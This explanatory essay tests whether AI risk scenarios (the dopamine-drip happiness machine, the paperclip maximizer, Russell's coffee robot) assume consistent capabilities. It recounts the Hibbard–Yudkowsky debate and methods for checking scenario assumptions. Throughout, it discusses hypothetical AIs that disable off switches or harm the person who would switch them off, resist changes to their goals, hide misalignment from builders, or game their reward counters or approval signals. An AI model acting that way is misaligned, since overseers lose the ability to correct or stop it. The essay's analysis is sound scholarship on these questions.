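# Are the capability assumptions in AI risk scenarios consistent with one another?

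## The scenarios and what they assume about the machine

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence include a short story. In one of the best known, engineers build a machine far more intelligent than any human being and tell it to make people happy. The machine works out that drugs produce happiness more easily and reliably than friendships or good jobs do, so it puts all of humanity on a permanent drip that nobody asked for, and people are unable to stop it.

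To overcome all human resistance, the machine in this story must be very good at predicting what people think and do. Yet it responds to "make people happy" in a way that any child would know is wrong. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called this a "glaring inconsistency". He argued that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make the world happy by rewiring everyone's brain for life in a bottle, so it is strange to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent. Defenders of the story reply that the machine may know what people meant but have no reason to act on it.

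The dispute is about capability assumptions, which are claims, stated or implied by a scenario, that an AI can or cannot do something. A scenario can consistently assume that an AI is unintelligent. For example, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a household robot that cooks the family cat because it does not realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. A scenario can seem contradictory when it combines a failing like this with the power to defeat humanity.

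### Terms

A world model is a system's representation of how the world works, which it uses to predict what will happen. A driver who avoids a certain road after heavy rain because it floods is relying on one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". By that definition, a good world model is a large part of intelligence, but it does not determine what goals the system pursues.

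A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, as a person might play the piano for enjoyment. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which hardly anyone feels an urge to do. People file because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of most other things they want.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, which an idealised agent tries to make as large as possible on average. Suppose a commuter scores arriving on time and dry at 10, on time but soaked at 6, and late at 0. On a rainy morning, the bus keeps the commuter dry but runs late three times in ten, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Cycling always gets the commuter there on time but soaked, so it is worth 6, and the commuter takes the bus.

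Few people have such a table in their heads, but Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses an argument from economics to explain why advanced machines might have something like it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling between the three, paying for each trip without ending up better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids losses of this kind only if it behaves as though it were maximising some utility function. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite its own code would remove this weakness. Bostrom was more cautious about the related case of inconsistent beliefs about probabilities, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit them may have little reason to correct them.

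What the utility function scores also matters a great deal. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its utility function is the number on the counter, the robot does best by raising the number directly instead of playing chess. If the function refers to games actually won in the world, changing the counter gains it nothing.

Superintelligence is the most demanding of these terms. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes the usual definition, which Bostrom gave in 2014, of a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but isn't superintelligent, because it does only arithmetic. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003),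 included "general wisdom, and social skills", which is even harder to reconcile with a machine that has no idea people would object to being drugged.

### Two claims about intelligence and goals

Most of the stories rely on two general claims, both set out in Bostrom's 2012 paper. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the thesis treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible machine. A machine could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

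The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not how likely engineers are to build the sand-counter. Bostrom noted that it also doesn't imply that installing a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as skill in reasoning from ends to means. Many people find it counterintuitive. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists some of their reasons, such as that a smart enough AI would be conscious, would therefore care about pain, and would end up caring about the pain of others. There is a long, separate argument about whether a general intelligence could keep a trivial goal after thinking about it.

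The other claim, which Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The idea goes back to Omohundro (2007). *The Basic AI Drives* described tendencies that advanced systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". It illustrates the reasoning with a chess robot, but none of the steps depends on anything specific to chess. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very low by its own utility function. More energy, matter and computing time would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them. A change to its utility function would probably lead to less chess in future, so it has a reason to prevent that too.

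The argument may also apply to machines with modest goals. Bostrom considered a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still raise the probability that there are exactly 32 and that they all meet the specification by checking repeatedly and gathering resources for further checks. Each round would raise the probability by less than the one before. But if acquiring extra resources has no drawback for the machine and no other action would serve its goal better, it has no reason to stop gathering them and checking.

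Omohundro made the broader claim, about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". Bostrom described what many agents are likely to do, and added that grabbing resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that faces rivals of similar power or lacks easy ways to turn raw matter into something useful. He also held that the thesis predicts which instrumental goals an agent would pursue, but not the particular actions it would take.

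### Three stories

The happiness story exists in several versions. Loosemore quotes one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, with the dopamine drip, and one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, in which the machine finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia that suits their present brains. Bostrom's 2014 book has a longer sequence, which IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarised on its website. Told to make people smile, the machine paralyses their faces into smiles. The programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, and it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Told to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. (Yudkowsky's story of a galaxy filled with tiny smiley faces is a close relative.)

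This sequence can occur even if the programmers are careful. Bostrom (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence* that no programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, so someone has to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers. The machine maximises whatever that definition picks out, which may differ from what the programmers meant.

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, a well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and the superintelligence ends up with making paperclips as its top goal. It turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. In *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the online community LessWrong, the machine also improves its own intelligence, because a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips.

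Russell's coffee story assumes a much less powerful machine. Someone sends a robot to fetch coffee and gives it no other objective. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch or act against anyone who might use it. In a 2019 public exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell modeled this as a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. The only reward is for delivering coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

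Let the reward be 1 and let *p* be the chance that the human intervenes before the coffee arrives. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *p* on average, and pressing the button is worth 1, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. The robot doesn't need hatred or a built-in survival instinct to prefer pressing. But this assumes that pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If it reduces the reward by *c*, pressing is better only when *p* is greater than *c*.

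| Story | What the machine must be able to do | What it must fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Understand human brains well enough to alter them; overcome everyone who objects | Grasp what people meant by "happy", or else act on what it grasps |
| Paperclips | Out-plan humanity; develop new technology on a vast scale; protect its goal from change | Give human life any weight of its own; abandon a pointless goal on reflection |
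| Coffee | Foresee that someone may switch it off; disable the switch or the person | Give weight to anything except coffee, including its owner's wish to be able to stop it |

Only the happiness story leaves open whether the machine lacks knowledge. In the other two, the machine lacks concern for what people want, and nothing in the plot requires it to be mistaken about what that is. Bostrom's 2003 paper seems to assume that it would not be mistaken. A few pages before the paperclip example, he suggested that people could use a superintelligence to work out what they really intend by their requests. Russell's remedy for the coffee robot also leaves its abilities alone and changes its objective. If the robot's purpose is to satisfy human values and it is uncertain what those are, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something wrong, so it gains by letting the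 person switch it off.

### Why the goals are so simple

According to LessWrong's entry, paperclips became the example partly because making them is a goal that is very unlikely to be implemented and carries little emotional load, whereas a machine built to win wars would lead readers to blame the war. Omohundro's chess robot has the same advantage, since chess sounds harmless. At the 2008 conference where he gave his talk, another speaker, Ron Arkin, had discussed military robots and joked that some in the audience might be wishing for a talk on chess machines. Omohundro used the joke to introduce his argument that even a chess robot could be dangerous.

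A single goal also keeps the reasoning short enough to check. Real systems have many objectives and constraints, and their designers revise them. Leaving these out is an idealisation, an assumption known to be false but made because it simplifies a problem without changing the point at issue. People discussing an idealised model can easily end up addressing different questions, as they did in the 2019 exchange. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that killing humans would be a poor strategy for a coffee robot, since humans might retaliate, which amounts to saying that *c* is large. Russell answered that pressing the button is the optimal solution in the model as he had defined it. Both were right. Russell had shown that a drive for self-preservation can come from an objective that doesn't include survival, and Zador was asking how often that drive would lead to killing in a world where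 killing is risky.

Bostrom openly described his 2003 paper as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few selected ideas. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of him, remarked that he "rarely makes concrete predictions" and called some of his best arguments "toylike". Some of the literature can still be criticized as prediction. Omohundro told his audience that a chess robot *will* resist being turned off unless its designers are very careful, and Loosemore had some reason to complain about categorical statements of what future machines "will" do. The paperclips are an illustration, but the claim that most capable goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and gather resources is about real machines and has to be defended as such.

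### The story and its conclusion

The three stories illustrate roughly the same conclusion, that a sufficiently capable machine whose final goal differs from what people want could do enormous harm without malice from anyone, including its makers. Many different plots would illustrate this. LessWrong's entry, for example, replaces making paperclips with eliminating cancer, which a machine could do by vaporising everyone who might get the disease.

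An objection to one plot may therefore leave the conclusion unaffected. The paperclip story is an example. Many readers took it to be about a machine that someone had instructed to make paperclips, with the lesson that people should be careful what they ask for. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the humans gave the machine some other goal, and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to us. A proof that no superintelligence could misunderstand an instruction would refute any version of the happiness story that depends on a misunderstanding, but not Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, in which the machine can understand its instructions perfectly.

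Some objections apply to all three scenarios. If high intelligence brought humane goals with it, for example, all three would fail, because each requires a capable machine that gives human beings no weight. A defender who abandons individual scenarios still needs to offer at least one in which the machine's abilities and failings are consistent, since otherwise there would be no reason to think the conclusion describes anything that could happen.

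## How two assumptions can conflict, and how to check

A critic who calls a scenario inconsistent may mean that it contradicts itself, that it conflicts with what people know about how abilities are related, that it uses one word in two senses, or only that it would require a large coincidence. Answering one of these charges may not answer the others. For example, showing that a scenario is free of contradiction does not show that it is at all likely.

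### Four faults

Two assumptions contradict each other if they cannot both be true, whatever the facts about machines turn out to be. For example, a scenario might assume that an AI outperforms every human at every cognitive task but is worse than a five-year-old at working out what a speaker means. Working out what a speaker means is a cognitive task, so no such machine is possible. The scenario proves nothing, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every conclusion, including that the machine is harmless.

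A small change in wording can remove a contradiction. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence requires superiority in *virtually* all domains, so a machine that failed only at interpreting requests might still qualify.

Other assumptions are logically compatible but conflict with a known regularity. A person could, without contradiction, speak fluent Portuguese and understand none of it. But speaking and understanding draw on the same vocabulary and grammar, so nobody expects to meet such a person. The AI equivalent is a machine that is very good at manipulating people but doesn't know what they want. A con artist has to know what the victim hopes for and fears, and it's hard to see how a machine could manipulate people without knowing this too. Still, the regularity comes mostly from experience with humans, and machines may not follow it. Chess programs beat world champions long before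 any program could hold a decent conversation. Researchers can measure how closely two abilities go together in AI systems.

Equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, can make assumptions seem to conflict when they don't, or hide a real conflict. For example, someone might argue that an AI that understands what people want will not drug them, that a superintelligence understands what people want, and that a superintelligence therefore will not drug them. The second premise is believable if "understands" means being able to predict what people will say and choose. But the first is believable only if it means something more like sympathising, since a good blackmailer can also predict his victims well. No single meaning makes both premises believable. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk also equivocates, by using "intelligence" in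 two senses.

Finally, two assumptions may be possible together but improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that a future AI has a 0.4 chance of being a strong manipulator and a 0.5 chance of being unable to read people's intentions. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. But if only 2 in 100 strong manipulators cannot read intentions, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, which is 25 times smaller. The overall chance of being unable to read intentions can still be 0.5, but then almost none of the AIs that cannot read intentions are strong manipulators.

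Dependence between assumptions can also make a scenario more likely. If 40% of AIs were strong manipulators and 50% of all AIs could conceal their plans, the chance that an AI could do both would be 0.2 if the two abilities were independent. That chance would rise to 0.36 if 90% of strong manipulators could conceal their plans.

Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. If six steps each have a 0.8 chance, given the ones before, the chance that all six happen is only about 0.26. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a disagreement about detailed scenarios. Proponents say that spelling out the steps forces critics to name the one they find implausible, while sceptics say that individually plausible steps can make an implausible whole. Both can be right. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control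 and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) splits a sudden-catastrophe scenario into six conditions, with separate thresholds for intelligence and knowledge, so a critic can accept that a superintelligence appears and still doubt that it would quickly acquire enough knowledge to be dangerous.

The probabilities in such a product have to be conditional on the earlier steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, gives the probability of misalignment (an AI's objective not fitting human welfare) on the condition that an AI takeover has occurred. It also includes a second path to catastrophe, in which the AI is aligned, so an AI catastrophe is more probable than any single scenario that leads to it. But evidence for one step doesn't establish that AI could cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that research on badly specified objectives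 can show that a particular kind of failure happens without establishing a probability of extinction.

### Checking assumptions in pairs

People who write scenarios for governments and companies can use general morphological analysis to find conflicting assumptions. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the late 1940s (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015, *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*). The planners choose the dimensions that matter and list a few possible conditions for each. A scenario combines one condition from every dimension. In a step called cross-consistency assessment, the planners compare the conditions two at a time and ask whether both could hold at once. If they couldn't, the planners rule out every scenario that contains that pair.

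Checking pairs of conditions rather than whole scenarios saves a great deal of work. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a model of Swedish rescue services' preparedness for accidents with hazardous materials. Its five dimensions have 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 conditions, which makes 768 scenarios but only 144 pairs to judge. Each new dimension multiplies the number of scenarios, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. A model with 100,000 scenarios needs no more than a few hundred judgments. According to Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, the assessment typically eliminates 90% or even 99% of the scenarios.

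The planners mark each pair as a good fit, possible but doubtful, or impossible, and write down why. Ritchey separates three kinds of reason: logical contradiction, practical impossibility, and undesirability. A Swedish model of bomb-shelter policy from the 1990s included two contradictory options, building shelters only in the largest cities and giving everyone shelter of the same quality. A Japanese study of disasters ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody yet knows how. In the rescue-service model, fire chiefs objected to supplying specialised equipment without proper training, which was possible but, they thought, bad policy. A check on AI scenarios should leave out objections of this last kind, because someone might release an untested superintelligence even though nobody should.

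The assessment, which Ritchey calls a "garbage detector", also often exposes ambiguous terms. When participants try to judge a pair, they find that they mean different things by the same word and have to redefine it.

He also insists that planners mark two conditions as incompatible only if they conflict directly. If the conflict depends on a third condition, marking the pair as incompatible rules out scenarios that could happen. For example, great intelligence and misreading an instruction seem to conflict because people assume that an intelligent machine has social skills. Marking this pair as impossible also rules out a machine that is brilliant at physics but has very poor social skills. Such a machine may be unlikely, but ruling it out needs a separate argument.

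Checking assumptions two at a time can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a machine doesn't realise anyone would object to its plan, its operators question it about its plans before release, and the plan still surprises them. Any two of these can easily be true together, but all three are hard to combine, because a machine that sees nothing wrong with its plan has no reason to hide it when asked.

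Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied the method to AI risk in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They used 14 dimensions, including how quickly AI capabilities advance, who develops them and how strong international governance is. The dimensions had 47 conditions in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked AI specialists, risk analysts and other interested people to rate the conditions, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. They removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, kept 1,120, and used a clustering program to group these into four scenarios. The scenario closest to the classic stories, a sudden leap by a single centralised system, came out as somewhat unlikely but highest in impact.

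The study offers little evidence on whether the classic stories are consistent. None of its dimensions concerns what a machine knows about people, so it doesn't address the conflict in the happiness story. Its scoring is also a poor guide to whether two conditions fit together. Kilian and colleagues averaged the likelihood ratings, so artificial general intelligence (0.51) and a competitive race to advanced AI (0.55) together scored 0.53. As a probability of both happening, 0.53 would be impossible, because it can't exceed the probability of the less likely one.

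Later uses of the method have also dealt with the world around the machine. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, combined it with expert consultation to write five scenarios for how the arrival of advanced AI could unfold. The Centre for Future Generations, where they work, describes their approach as a pragmatic blend and doesn't present it as a replicable method. In a different field, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) used a language model to supply arguments about each pair of conditions. People then scored the pairs from 0 to 3 and rejected those below 2. Researchers could use a similar procedure for the abilities of a single machine.

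### Unstated premises

People who argue about AI leave many of their assumptions unstated, and a reader has to notice an assumption before checking it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments about the risks and effects of AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Of the 1,943 conclusions they collected, 76.0% had a supporting argument with at least one unstated premise. For instance, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligence permanently would take extremely complex software that stays free of bugs for a century or more. He did not state the premise that nobody has ever produced such software.

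Speakers stated more than nine in ten of their factual claims and forecasts, but left unstated 32.3% of their causal claims, 39.7% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgments. This matters for the scenarios because capability assumptions are often causal claims ("a machine that can design drugs can also get them made") or depend on a definition of intelligence. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and traced about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements to causal claims and forecasts, and 19% to claims about current facts.

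The language models inferred the missing premises on the assumption that speakers meant their arguments to be coherent. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But if an argument is inconsistent, a premise chosen to make it coherent may hide the inconsistency, and the speaker might reject that premise if asked.

### A test, worked on the happiness story

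These points suggest a simple procedure for checking any scenario about a dangerous machine:

1. Go through the story event by event and write down everything the machine must know or be able to do.
2. Write down everything the machine must lack.
3. Look for a required item and a missing item that draw on the same ability, and make sure that each word keeps one meaning throughout.
4. For each conflict, ask whether the missing item is knowledge or motivation.
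5. Restate the story to remove the conflict, then repeat the test on the new version.

The happiness story below is the version that critics find absurd, in which the machine sincerely believes that the drip is what people asked for.

| Event | What the machine needs | What it must lack |
|---|---|---|
| It receives the request | The ability to connect "people" and "happy" with real people and their moods | Knowledge that the speaker did not mean drugs |
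| It chooses the drip | Knowledge of what causes happiness and how reliably | Concern for friendship or work, except as sources of pleasure |
| It makes and distributes the drug | Chemistry, engineering, money, suppliers who cooperate | Nothing |
| It overcomes resistance | The ability to foresee who will object and how to stop them | Knowledge that people do not want the drip |

The last row contradicts itself, because a machine that foresees people fighting to keep the drip out of their arms knows that they don't want it. A defender can easily fix this by dropping that row's assumption that the machine lacks this knowledge. The machine then knows people will object but still thinks the speaker meant the drip.

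The repaired version is possible. A child who asks a parent to make a toothache stop may scream at the dentist's, and the parent can reasonably think that the request covered the visit. But a conflict remains between the first row and the last. To defeat everyone who objects, the machine has to predict what people believe, what they value and what they will do. Working out what a speaker meant by "happy" takes the same skill and looks easier, particularly as the speaker is presumably among those objecting. This conflict is a clash with a regularity, and the illustrative figure of 0.008 applies to it.

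The next step is to ask whether the machine lacks knowledge or motivation. If it lacks knowledge, the two assumptions still conflict. If it lacks motivation, it knows that the speaker meant ordinary happiness but has a different final goal, such as maximizing pleasure as its designers defined it. Motivation isn't an ability, and being good at predicting people doesn't make the machine more likely to have it unless understanding people tends to produce concern for them, a claim that needs a separate defence.

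Running the test again on this version turns up two new assumptions. The first is that the builders wanted one goal and produced another, and the second is that they didn't notice in time. The machine's skill with people makes the second easier to believe, since a machine that knows its builders would object has a reason to hide its goal and the ability to do so. The first still needs an explanation, because it isn't obvious why a machine able to understand the intended goal would end up with a different one. The restated story's assumptions about the machine's abilities are consistent, but that doesn't show how likely the story is.

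Another version of the story keeps the machine's ignorance but drops its skill with people. The machine might be a superb chemist with no social sense that releases its drug into the air before anyone knows about it. This removes the conflict but makes the machine less formidable, because it must now get materials and deal with any survivors without being able to predict what people will do.

### When a false assumption does no harm

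Some assumptions in AI risk scenarios are deliberately false, like the frictionless surfaces in physics calculations. The philosopher Catherine Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, called such devices "felicitous falsehoods". They depart from the facts but share certain features with them, and make those features easier to see. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, went further and argued that a model ought to leave some things out, because too much information hides the pattern. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, defended the view that truth is the basic standard in inquiry, and argued that its supporters can plausibly respond to Elgin's examples. On either view, anyone assessing a scenario still has to distinguish harmless falsehoods from harmful ones.

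Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues address this problem for arguments about AI in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They distinguish a felicitous falsehood, which is deliberately inaccurate, from a useful assumption, which people accept for the sake of argument whether or not it is true. The claim that a machine has exactly one final goal could be a felicitous falsehood, while the claim that someone will build a superintelligence is a useful assumption.

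They note that in simple physical cases, people know how large an idealisation's error is and when the idealisation breaks down, and can check both against the real system. Russell's coffee robot comes close to this standard in theory, because anyone can add the missing penalty for attacking a person to the model and work out exactly when the robot's choice changes. Omitting the penalty doesn't undermine Russell's point about self-preservation, but it makes the model misleading as a way to predict how often robots will attack people.

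Nobody can measure the error in this way for a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Barrett and colleagues put it in the hardest of four categories, where there are no predecessors to learn from and the idealisations are in dispute. They still tried their approach on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and accepted several of its premises as felicitous falsehoods. One was that people should model AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, as having the goal of seeking power. Another was that a powerful misaligned AI will hide its misalignment until it is confident of winning. They also accepted that capability grows with computing power and data, but only as a description of the past, since the trend might not continue up to superintelligence.

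These verdicts look generous, because part of their support is theoretical and no one can yet say how far the premises are from the truth. The same researchers were stricter in a more ordinary case, an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its code. They examined four simplifications from a Google DeepMind safety argument and accepted none of them as a felicitous falsehood. One of the four treated an AI's ability to act unnoticed as equivalent to a human's.

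When nobody can measure the error, a rough check is to replace the false assumption with one closer to the truth and see whether the conclusion still holds. The assumption that the paperclip machine has only one final goal passes this check, because a machine with a hundred final goals would be about as dangerous to people if none of those goals gave any weight to human life. The assumption that the happiness machine is ignorant fails in any version where ignorance causes the disaster. That machine is trying to do what people meant, so it would not build the drip if it understood them.

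## The machine that misreads its instructions

A machine that fails to do what someone asked may have misread the request, forming a false belief about what the speaker meant, or disregarded it, understanding what the speaker meant but not being motivated to do it. Critics who find the happiness story absurd usually assume it is about misreading, which is usually not what its defenders mean. The two sides have been misunderstanding each other in this way since at least 2003.

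### Smiling faces

The argument grew out of a proposal for making machines safe. Bill Hibbard, a visualization specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distrusted rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because they are ambiguous, and he could picture a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested giving machines values instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. He also warned against reducing these values to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness, for example, might learn to cause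 the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky warned of a different danger in May 2003, writing on a public mailing list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's machine. The machine would seem to work well as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose the fight if it tried.

Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that intelligence does not work this way. He argued that an intelligent mind uses its world model to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and that this model would connect happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and a meaningful job, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. Babies start by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and develop a rich attachment to their mothers. Hibbard said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that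 his model of the world never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Four days earlier, in the same discussion, Hibbard (2003) had written that "values and intelligence are independent". He was answering someone who thought a machine devoted to human happiness could never be more intelligent than humans, and he meant that such a goal doesn't limit intelligence. But the remark also weakens the story about the baby. If values and intelligence are independent, a more intelligent machine will have a better model of human happiness but may still be rewarded by the same smiles. Human children do enrich their early values as they learn, but Hibbard needed a reason to think that every intelligent machine would too.

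The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He used Hibbard's 2001 proposal to illustrate technical failure, in which code runs as written but doesn't do what its programmers think it does. Suppose they train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. If the network puts a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human, a powerful enough machine that took its values from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Yudkowsky compared this with an often-told story about a US Army network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days.

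Between 5 and 15 June the two men exchanged five emails under the subject line *Two draft papers*. Hibbard (2006) began by objecting that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that a molecular smiley would not fool it. His 2004 design had also dropped the permanent recogniser. In that design the machine keeps learning what human happiness looks like, and its reward for getting this right is the agreement of the people around it.

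Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the program is the machine, so there is no separate machine to review the program and reject it if something seems wrong. A network the size of a galaxy, he wrote, would make the same mistake if it were trained on the same tank photographs, and the mistake is foolish only relative to what the trainers intended. He added that a young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to correct it for liking them. By the time it can, its programmers' frowns count for very little compared with the number of smileys it could make.

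In his second email, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. If Yudkowsky thought that machines that learn from rewards could not become intelligent, Hibbard wrote, he should quote not Hibbard but the researcher Eric Baum, who had defended the opposite view in a book. If he thought that they could become intelligent but not friendly, he should test his argument on a better design. Hibbard described a machine that recognises emotions as accurately as any person, models what makes each individual happy in the long run, and counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people.

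In the most important message, sent on 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) said he was predicting a failure of friendliness, and he separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Discriminating between two things means only noticing that they differ, and any superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile. Classifying them requires deciding which things belong together, which the things themselves don't determine.

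In Yudkowsky's example, the trainers show the machine three smiles, labelled plus, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled minus. Years later it meets eighteen new things, including two smiles and three molecular smileys. One rule puts only the two smiles in the plus class, while another also includes the three molecular smileys. Both rules fit the fifteen training examples perfectly, so the machine cannot learn from them which rule its trainers wanted, and more computing power won't help. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design had the same weakness, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

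Hibbard (2006) answered that people agree very widely about what is and isn't a human being. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with their classifications. The version of his complaint that later critics quote comes from *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a web page that Yudkowsky had offered to cite in the chapter. There he wrote that the story assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

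The machine in the email of 12 June can easily tell molecular smileys from people, so this description doesn't fit it. It couldn't mass-produce the smileys if it mistook them for people. A scenario in which a machine did both would contradict itself, but Yudkowsky didn't describe one.

Hibbard's point about agreement is better, but whether the machine classifies things as people do still depends on whether it is rewarded for agreeing with them. A superintelligence would almost certainly learn what people mean by "human", but its builders would still have to connect that knowledge to its rewards, however intelligent it was.

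The machine could prefer molecular smileys even if the recogniser gave each one a very low score. Suppose a human smile scores 1, a molecular smiley scores a millionth of that, and the machine tries to maximise the total. If each smiley weighs a trillionth of a gram, the matter in one 70-kilogram person would make 70 quadrillion of them, with a total score of 70 billion. The disaster in this example comes from adding up the scores, which supports Hibbard's early warning about single numbers.

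In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the critics were imagining a "ghost-in-the-machine", an agent that already has sensible motives, receives its code as instructions, and can either refuse to follow them or interpret them kindly. Loosemore replied that a machine could check itself without a ghost, because another part of the program, which he called checking code, could compare the machine's goals with what the programmers said they intended.

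Yudkowsky had already called such a check an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, since a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would have to consult them before rewiring them. Each is right about a different design. If the machine must consult its programmers before it does anything else, it needs their consent to rewire them. But if it只 tries to increase their approval, approval from a rewired brain may count as much as any other. Builders who choose the first design avoid Yudkowsky's objection, but they still have to get the machine to recognise genuine consent, which is also a classification problem.

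### Common sense

Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, named the puzzle. The singularity is the hypothetical time when machines begin to improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, and the paradox is that people fear these machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Yampolskiy imagined scientists ordering a superintelligence to make all people happy. It might lobotomise everyone, surgically fix their faces into smiles, or give them a daily cocktail of cocaine, Ecstasy and other drugs. It might also kill everyone, because "all people are happy" is logically true when there are no people. The machine would choose whichever method was quickest or used the fewest resources.

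Hibbard offered the mismatch as a reason to reject the scenario. Yampolskiy took it as a danger and spent most of his paper reviewing ways to deal with it, from outlawing faster processors to confining the machine. He mentioned in passing that one could deny the problem, on the grounds that a superintelligence by definition has at least average common sense and will act accordingly. But a machine could have common sense without acting on it. In his examples, the machine need not believe that the scientists wanted lobotomies. It only needs to treat their instruction as a test that any plan must pass, and then look for the easiest plan that passes.

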